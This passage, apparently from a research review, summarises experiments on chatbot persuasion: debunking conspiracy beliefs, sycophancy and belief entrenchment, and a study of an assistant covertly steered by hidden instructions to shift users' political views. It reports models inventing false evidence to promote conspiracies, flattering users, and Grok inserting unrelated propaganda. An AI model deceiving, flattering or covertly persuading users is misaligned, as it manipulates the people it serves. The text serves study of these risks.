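*Just the Facts* investigated why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. Belief still fell by about 9 to 14 points when the researchers revealed the chatbot's aim, halved the length of its replies, told it only to inform, or presented the exchange as a debate. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so smaller ones may have gone unnoticed.

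The clear exception was a chatbot instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It still said the theory was false, and it told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. Fluency and warmth were evidently not enough to reduce belief much. The result does not show that the evidence has to be true, because the researchers asked the chatbot to argue only for the correct side.

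In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. The researchers first used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Average belief started at 55, rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it debunked it. There was no neutral conversation for comparison, so the gap of almost 26 points between the two randomised groups is more certain than the size of either change.

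The ordinary GPT-4o did almost as well in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points when promoting the theory and lowering it by 12.9 when debunking it. Its safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. In both experiments, people rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's.

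In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by about as much as before, 11.0 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the chatbot did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often argued against the theory instead, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points.

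That implies a rise of about 7.8 points in the remaining 85%. By this estimate, less persuasive arguments account for slightly more than half of the reduction from 11.9 to 4.6, and conversations in which the chatbot refused or switched sides account for the rest. The split is approximate because the second and third experiments had separate samples and because the chatbot may have refused more often on the theories that were hardest to defend.

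The fourth experiment compared four leading models from early 2026. The researchers gave the models permission to invent evidence and used an AI fact-checker to rate their claims.

| Model | Change in belief when asked to promote the theory | False claims in those conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 89% |
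| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 4% |

When asked to debunk conspiracy theories, Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief in them by 17 to 25 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories and argued against them in 62% of cases. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists such requests, but the other three developers had not done so.

The experiments suggest that people respond to specific claims that seem like evidence and cannot tell during a conversation which claims are true. Chatbots could also raise belief without false claims. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A chatbot can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, so checking each sentence would not catch every misleading argument.

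Debunking had some advantages over promotion. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 7% in the promoting group. The difference was larger for what people said they would post on social media. In the fourth experiment, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking, while promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9 points, which was not quite significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. However, these were mock posts that participants did not have to publish.

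### Correcting a belief the chatbot has just created

After the conversations promoting false claims, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted those claims. One participant initially gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The first conversation raised the rating to 99, and the correction lowered it to 10.

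On average, the correction in the first experiment lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, they ended 3.2 points below. This is the opposite of backfire. However, people who had only heard the case against the theory ended 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting level, respectively, so belief fell about 6 to 10 points less among those who were misled and then corrected. That looks like continued influence from the lies, although the comparison is imperfect because the correction targeted particular false claims, while the debunking conversation could attack the whole theory.

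The researchers also corrected participants within minutes, just after admitting they had deceived them, which gave participants a strong clue about the answer the researchers wanted. They corrected everyone who had been misled, for good ethical reasons, so the study cannot show how long the false belief would otherwise have lasted. Someone who hears a chatbot's lies in ordinary life may never get a correction.

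### Did anyone move the wrong way?

Average belief can fall even when a minority of people become more convinced. The direct test compares the share of people whose belief rating rose after a debunking conversation with the share whose rating rose after a neutral one, since some ratings always rise by chance.

The debunking trials mostly report average changes and the share of people who cross the midpoint of the belief scale. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 23.1% of people who started above the midpoint ended below it after debunking, compared with 1.5% after a neutral chat. This shows that debunking led many more people to give up their theory, but not how many came to believe it more strongly. The corrected 2024 data are public and include each person's ratings before and after the conversation, so other researchers can count how many people's belief grew stronger.

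Costello, Pennycook and Rand looked for groups in which belief might have risen. They used a machine-learning method to predict the effect for people with different combinations of age, trust, political views and other characteristics. Every predicted effect was a fall in belief, ranging from 6.6 to 20.5 points. This is fairly strong evidence against the kind of subgroup backfire reported in the older literature, but it can't rule out backfire in a few individuals who differ from others with the same characteristics.

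The scale makes it hard to detect people whose belief grew stronger. Participants in *Just the Facts* started at about 81 on average, which left only 19 points of room to rise, and anyone who started at 100 and became more certain would be recorded as unchanged. The spread of ratings widened in the first experiment, from an SD of 15.6 to 24.6. Backfire in a minority could cause this, but so could some people abandoning the theory while others kept it, which is more likely when there is so little room to rise.

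The uncertain participants in the study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues could have moved a long way in either direction, and their average belief fell by 11 to 13 points in the three GPT-4o experiments. However, the worldview theory does not predict a backfire effect among people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the transcripts of the 2024 conversations and found that the participants most invested in a theory often pushed back. Averages can miss this resistance. One participant told the chatbot that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Wardle and her colleagues warn that the experience could reinforce some people's beliefs. That is possible, but people can argue back without becoming more convinced. In the experiment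 by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who had read a warning about bias argued more and still moved towards the chatbot's position.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the only study here that reports backfire, but it tested framing rather than correction. In it, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate budget facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, another to favour increases, and the third was neutral. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. But a third of conservatives held more firmly to their original preference after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, as did more than half of liberals after talking to the one that favoured increases.

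These shares mean little without the share of similar people who moved the same way after the neutral chat. The groups are also small. Dividing 336 people among three chatbots leaves about 112 for each, and dividing them again by politics leaves fewer. Another 178 people dropped out or didn't complete enough of the study, which could distort the result if those who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory and ask for replications. This experiment can't establish that people react differently to an appeal to values they reject than to a fact, although they may well do so.

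### How far the results reach

The wording of the statements participants rated explains little of the effect. Each participant rated a summary of their own words, which often included the evidence they had given, so someone might lower the rating because one piece of evidence was wrong while still believing in the plot. But when *Just the Facts* left the evidence out of the summary, belief fell by 13.3 points, slightly more than usual. In the trials after the attacks on Trump and Kirk, agreement with a fixed statement that there was a cover-up or conspiracy also fell, by about 7 points.

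The objection that the participants were willing volunteers is harder to answer. They had agreed to take a paid survey, describe their theory to researchers and discuss it with a chatbot. People who think universities are part of the plot would probably have declined. Some evidence suggests that the effect doesn't depend on unusually open or attentive people. In a separate sample of less attentive survey-takers, the original 2024 analysis found that belief fell by 11 points. *Just the Facts* reports that in the first 2024 experiment, the effect was still about 12 points among people who scored well below average on a measure of open-minded thinking. This makes the results more credible for reluctant participants, but not for people who would never take part. It also doesn't show whether believers would seek out such a conversation in daily life.

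In *Just the Facts*, a single written message from the AI, tailored to the person's theory, had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The interval runs from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may add a good deal or nothing. After the attack on Trump, a static list of known facts lowered belief in people's own theories by only about 1 point compared with an irrelevant chat, and the result was much the same after Kirk's killing. The most important factor seems to be whether the evidence answers the person's own reasons. A human expert could also provide such evidence, though not for thousands of people at once.

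Chatbots make mistakes even when they argue for the right side. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked the ordinary GPT-4o to debunk theories, 4.5% of its checkable claims were false. It made about 12 or 13 such claims per conversation, so roughly one false claim appeared in every two conversations. The AI fact-checker also rated about 2% of the participants' theories as true, and a chatbot instructed to debunk whatever it is given will argue against those too. Instructing chatbots to be accurate seems a better default than instructing them to debunk, since it reduced their persuasive effect only slightly.

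It is still uncertain whether the change lasts, because only one of the two 2024 experiments included a two-month follow-up. In that experiment, the effect did not measurably fade. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions had gone within a month. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the lack of fading, because the 2024 effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that everyone missing had returned to their original belief. The change may last longer because a person who learns why a particular piece of evidence is wrong has less need to remember the whole argument, whereas an opinion about a policy depends on many considerations that keep changing.

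Later studies tested the harder question of whether debunking one theory makes people more sceptical of the next, and their results are mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property. People who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden from most people. A study done after Kirk's killing found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, although belief in general conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month after the conversation.

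## Whether chatbots entrench beliefs

In the debunking trials, researchers told the chatbot to argue with people. Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with people more, and many researchers fear that this entrenches their existing beliefs. The fear combines three claims that need separate tests: that chatbots make people's views more extreme, make people more confident, and make people less responsive to later evidence.

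Suppose some people who lean towards believing the bus-lane rumour talk to a chatbot that agrees with them, while others do not. Everyone rates the rumour and their own certainty from 0 to 100, reads the ambulance records, and rates the rumour again. The table shows two possible results for the chatbot group.

| Group | Rating | Certainty | Rating after the records | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 70 | 50 | 58 | 12 |
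| Chatbot, result A | 80 | 65 | 68 | 12 |
| Chatbot, result B | 80 | 65 | 77 | 3 |

In result A, the chatbot has made people more extreme and more confident, but the records correct their belief as effectively as anyone else's. The belief has become harder to correct only in result B.

Even a smaller fall in belief doesn't prove that people are discounting evidence. Suppose the records should cut the odds that the rumour is true by three-quarters. Someone who thought it 70% likely should then drop to 37%, while someone who thought it 95% likely should drop only to 83%, even though both gave the records the same weight.

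### How agreement could harden a belief

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

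United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes how a chatbot's agreement could create a feedback loop. In its example, a user suggests that she has found a secret pattern in stock market data, and the chatbot agrees. Her confidence grows, she proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again. In the mathematical model behind this account, even a person who weighs evidence perfectly can spiral into delusion.

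Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how people could become overconfident even if they reason without bias. The chatbot offers examples that fit the user's idea, and the user treats them as a representative sample. So each example seems to be new evidence for the idea, although the chatbot would have offered examples that fit a different idea just as easily.

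An experiment tested this on 557 people with a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences. After each one, participants could revise their guess, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
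| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly. Most of the gap between the first and last rows arose because random sequences greatly reduced people's confidence in wrong guesses. (The gap may be somewhat inaccurate, because 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.) People responded strongly to contrary evidence when they saw it, and the default chatbot did harm mainly by not showing it. We can't tell from the experiment whether a long period of agreement would have weakened that response.

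### One conversation with an agreeable chatbot

The best-known evidence for the first two claims comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate some people's views and to question others'. They gave it no special instructions for a third group, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

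Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. The facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This agrees with the debunking trials, in which a warm chatbot that gave no evidence changed beliefs very little.

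The group without special instructions is the most relevant to everyday use. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. Their results therefore show what a chatbot can do when told to be agreeable, which may differ from what it does by default.

Cheng and colleagues studied a different kind of belief, people's conviction that they were right in a personal conflict. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those with a non-sycophantic one, and they were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and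 read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to repair the relationship.

These results held up when Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The comparison group is a bigger problem because, in the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the Reddit users who had blamed the writer. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of praise and criticism, and the contribution of each is unknown because every group received advice. The researchers also picked conflicts in which GPT-4o sided with someone Reddit had blamed, so the effect may be smaller in disputes where the user has a better case. For the live conversations, they looked for ambiguous conflicts so that people's beliefs would have room to change, according to the 2025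 version of the article.

A later experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested 1,099 people with conflict scenarios. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the difference found in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from its critical chatbot, although the two experiments did not measure quite the same thing.

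### An ordinary chatbot compared with none

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. They took 30 decisions from an earlier study, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten of them. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes to a chatbot that imitated ChatGPT's usual style.

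The chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the person's leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 SD, from 1.03 SD without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77% and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Agreement pushed people apart, but only enough to cancel the effect of the useful information in the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect flattery and discount it. In support of this, they found that the chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly. Batista and Griffiths, by contrast, assume that users take the chatbot's examples at face value.

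After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were also more confident that they had made the best decision, and they were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Confidence can therefore rise while views become less extreme, and the increase is sometimes justified.

The wide range of decisions is a strength because the average doesn't depend on one item and the researchers could not pick tasks to suit their hypothesis. But participants had formed their leanings only moments earlier, about problems they had just read, so there was much less to entrench than with a political conviction someone has held for 20 years.

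*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares how ordinary chatbots and deliberative polls change political opinions. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again to measure how considering the issue changed their opinions. The study used 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six leading models, which were not told to persuade anyone. Three-quarters discussed a group of the proposals and the rest discussed travel.

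Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but the travel conversations produced no such pattern. The shifts were modest compared with those in studies where researchers instructed chatbots to persuade. Individual ratings changed by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, but this figure counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who simply answered inconsistently.

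Unlike the polls, the chatbot conversations did not reduce disagreement. In the polls, the SD of opinions fell by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31. After the chatbot conversations, the SD rose by about 0.1 and the party gap hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, but they did not test this. The rise in SD was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence of entrenchment. The rise could also mean that the conversations persuaded some people more than others.

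### Weeks of conversation

If a chatbot's agreement works through a feedback loop, a study of a single conversation could miss most of its effect. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some used no AI, while the others discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, whereas a spiral would have made it grow. They were also no more likely than the neutral group to rate themselves above average, although Rathje and colleagues had found that effect after one conversation.

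However, the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so it could not build on a theory that a user had developed the week before, as a chatbot with a long memory might. The participants also discussed relationships and habits rather than politics or conspiracies. Ibrahim and colleagues did find a different kind of possible harm. The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social life than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

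The other long study is harder to interpret. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed four weekly conversations between 770 Italians and one of four models. Each person discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. Afterwards they used sliders to report how strongly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed it. Their convictions stayed fairly stable from week to week.

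That does not rule out entrenchment, because the study describes no group that went without the conversations. People also first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the ratings would not show any hardening during it. The study measured each outcome with a single slider of unknown reliability. Of 2,545 people invited, only 814 finished all four conversations, and those who disliked arguing with a chatbot may have dropped out.

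Carrillo and colleagues based the title's claim about susceptible people on a search of many traits for predictors. They found that people who trusted AI, were agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed thinking reported more change. The finding needs replication, as do the results for groups that seemed to backfire. People who trust AI may also be more willing to say that it influenced them.

### The lock-in hypothesis

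A chatbot could also entrench beliefs across a population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn from people, repeat what they have learned to other people, and then learn from them again. A user who hears the chatbot repeat her own opinion may count it as a second, independent opinion. If millions of people do this, they could all become confident in the same false belief.

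In their mathematical model, many users and one chatbot estimate an unknown quantity and learn from each other's estimates. The outcome depends on

number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

Trust is 1 if someone takes another's estimate to be as reliable as it appears, and 0.1 if they give it a tenth of that weight. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, repeated opinions outweigh new observations and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 users, trust of 0.1 in each direction brings the product to 1. But the model leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues also note that trust in each person may shrink as the group grows, so a large population would not necessarily exceed the threshold.

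They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. The simulated people held opinions on a topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work among language models told to trust an authority, but real people might behave differently.

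The only real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics and religion were in users' messages. Over a year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety also turned downward on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

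Nobody assigned the updates at random, and other things may have changed on the same dates. People's messages are also an indirect measure of their beliefs, since someone who starts using a better model for office work will write less about religion without changing any religious belief. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask for randomised trials.

The lock-in hypothesis predicts that people's opinions will become more alike, whereas a chatbot that agrees with each user should push people on opposite sides further apart. Almost any change in the spread of opinion would therefore fit one of these predictions, so for a test to be useful, researchers have to specify beforehand which one they are testing.

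### Whether people still respond to evidence

None of these experiments directly tested the third claim, that people become less responsive to later evidence. A direct test would randomly assign people to an agreeable chatbot or an unrelated conversation, then randomly assign half of each group to read a correction. If agreement hardens beliefs, the correction should have less effect on those who talked to the agreeable chatbot. Even with 500 people in each of the four groups and ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment that measured beliefs only at the end could reliably detect a difference in the correction's effect only if it were about 6 points or more.

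The closest evidence comes from the experiments in which one chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory and a second then corrected its claims. People were clearly still open to evidence after the first conversation, but they had held their new belief for only a few minutes.

### People who choose agreement

In the randomised experiments on sycophancy, researchers assigned people a chatbot, but people ordinarily choose their own, and those who most want agreement may be the most affected by it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. The less sycophantic version in that study was already fairly agreeable, so people may like flattery only in moderation.

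Researchers could study whether chatbots entrench beliefs by asking people which chatbot they prefer and then assigning them one at random. That would show how an agreeable chatbot affects the people who would have picked it.

The most alarming evidence comes from cases in which people became delusional during long conversations with a chatbot. Doctors and researchers are debating whether this is a separate condition, the question in the subtitle of *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). These cases can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many users became delusional, how many people used chatbots in the same way, and how many of them would have become delusional anyway.

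ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. If 2 in every 10,000 people develop delusions each year for reasons unrelated to AI, about 200,000 of those users would become delusional within a year. Many would probably tell ChatGPT about their beliefs, and their transcripts could show it agreeing with delusions it had not caused. The reported cases could also be a small fraction of the real number, since most people who become delusional never come to the attention of a journalist or researcher.

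Existing experiments are far too small to show whether sycophantic chatbots make a small share of users delusional. If three weeks with such a chatbot made 1 person in 10,000 delusional, there would be an average of 0.14 cases in a study of 1,364 people, even if all of them used it. The same risk across a billion users would mean 100,000 cases. AI companies could measure this risk better by releasing a less sycophantic version to a random share of users and comparing how often signs of delusion appear in the two groups' conversations.

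## From paid conversations to ordinary use

An AI company that ran trials on its own users would also learn how often those users talk to a chatbot about politics. Most experiments on AI persuasion can't show this, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People must first receive a message, then accept it. The effect on a whole population is therefore

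average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those people

Suppose reading the ambulance records lowers belief in the bus-lane rumour by 7 points, but only 2% of residents read them. Average belief across the city then falls by 0.14 points. Nyhan's point that corrections often miss the people who need them is also about whether people receive the message. A survey experiment delivers the message to every participant, so it measures only whether they accept it.

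Multiplying a survey result by a realistic estimate of the share of people who would receive the message in ordinary life can still give the wrong answer, because those people differ from paid participants. For example, people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more engaged in politics than average, and politically engaged people tend to be harder to persuade.

### What a persuaded voter costs

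Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for both steps by estimating what a campaign would have to pay to change one voter's mind. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by people. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for lower tuition fees for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later, and the researchers used this figure for both methods.

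For advertising, they assumed that a campaign pays $50 for 1,000 views of an unskippable YouTube ad. They also assumed that an ad has only 1% of its survey effect in ordinary life, which reduces a 5-point effect to 0.05 points. The campaign then persuades one voter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

To find out what a conversation costs, the researchers tried to recruit people for one by buying ads on Meta, which owns Facebook, and by using Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The table includes the cost of running the chatbot.

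| How the researchers found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ads, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the ad's effect would survive outside a survey, but didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked, whose answers went as high as 60%, with a median of 14%. With the median, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot conversations. The chatbot's effect probably needs to be reduced too, since Chen and colleagues noticed that people from Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people who came through Meta. If its real effect were half as large, its cost per persuaded voter would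 double to between $96 and $148.

Also, a "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their mind about tuition fees, which is easier to achieve than a change of vote. If the effect were 2 points, close to what Lin and colleagues found for a conversation supporting Kamala Harris, each persuaded voter would cost $120 to $184. In the 2026 experiments on the same tuition policy, newer models raised support by about 20 points instead of 13. If the same proportion of that effect lasted, the cost would fall to $31 to $48.

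Chen and colleagues conclude that advertising is much easier to scale up than chatbot conversations, but the difference is smaller than their figures make it seem. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so if 5% of those who talk to the chatbot change their minds, talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered $1, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At the same 5% rate, the Meta ad persuades about one person for every 2,300 who see it, almost the same as YouTube's one in 2,000. The rates are similar because the chatbot persuades a much larger share of the people who receive its message, which makes up for how few of them there are.

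### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to recruit anyone, but most of its users' conversations aren't about the subject on which it might want to influence them. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for a conversation where the subject fit.

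In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how well this works. They built an AI assistant with web search, voice conversations and image generation, then emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the volunteers had used the assistant for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

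- For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without these instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot. Everyone else had a final chat about autumn.

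In the hidden instructions, the researchers told the assistant to look for conversations that touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. They chose this policy because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is relevant to many everyday questions. They paid people in all three groups $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

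After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics about money and the economy to every participant's home screen. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned at least once. The assistant had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

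The stealth group moved 0.034 SD towards the assistant's side (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved people 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). If the question about a $1,500 monthly payment had been a ballot proposal, the hidden arguments would have moved about 1 percentage point of the vote (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation 21 points (17 to 25).

The stealth effect that Velez and colleagues report is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the expected direction. They registered this choice in advance, so it is legitimate. But the effect could be anywhere from practically nothing to twice the estimate, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed a significant change.

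### Why the hidden arguments did so little

An obvious explanation is that many people never received the message. Among those who took the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly arguing for its side. If the instructions affected only people who received an argument, the average effect on them was

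0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If everyone who received a hidden argument had moved by the open conversation's 0.36 SD, the stealth group as a whole would have moved by about 0.18 SD. Only about half the group received a hidden argument, which accounts for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap and leaves a factor of five to explain.

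The hidden arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and people in the stealth group averaged only about 1.2 conversations containing arguments for the assigned side. People in an open chat can also raise objections and get answers, whereas a passing remark in a conversation about a household budget is easy to ignore.

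The time between the argument and the survey probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some people in the stealth group had received their last argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect on those who received an argument was about 0.14 SD. For openings in the previous seven days, it was 0.09 SD. These people were not randomly selected, so other differences could explain the pattern, but it is what we would expect if the arguments' effect faded.

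Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. They cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. In the earlier British experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. If the same share lasted here, the open conversation's effect would fall to about 0.14 SD, only twice the adjusted effect of the hidden arguments. A month of fading may be too much to assume for this comparison, since much of the stealth group's exposure came in the last three weeks. But comparing the open conversation's immediate effect with a stealth effect that had already partly faded still overstates the gap between them.

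Some of the gap could also be a demand effect, because the open conversation's purpose was much clearer than the stealth assistant's. People rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher on "trying to persuade me" than others rated the neutral chat. For the stealth assistant, the difference was 0.13 SD.

The experiment can't separate demand effects from the effect of argument length, because the open conversation had both the stronger clue to the chatbot's aim and the longer argument. Researchers could separate them by giving some people a short argument and others a long one, and revealing the chatbot's aim to a random half of each group. They could also add the tests for demand effects used in other survey experiments.

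A pilot with the same volunteers comes closer to separating the two. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest, to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer significant.

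Both halves discussed the same topic and neither knew about the instructions, so demand effects should mostly cancel out. This suggests that a chatbot can influence people without revealing its aim when they spend a whole conversation on the topic. But demand effects don't necessarily explain the difference between 0.17 and 0.36, because the topics were different and the comparison group in the pilot heard arguments for both sides.

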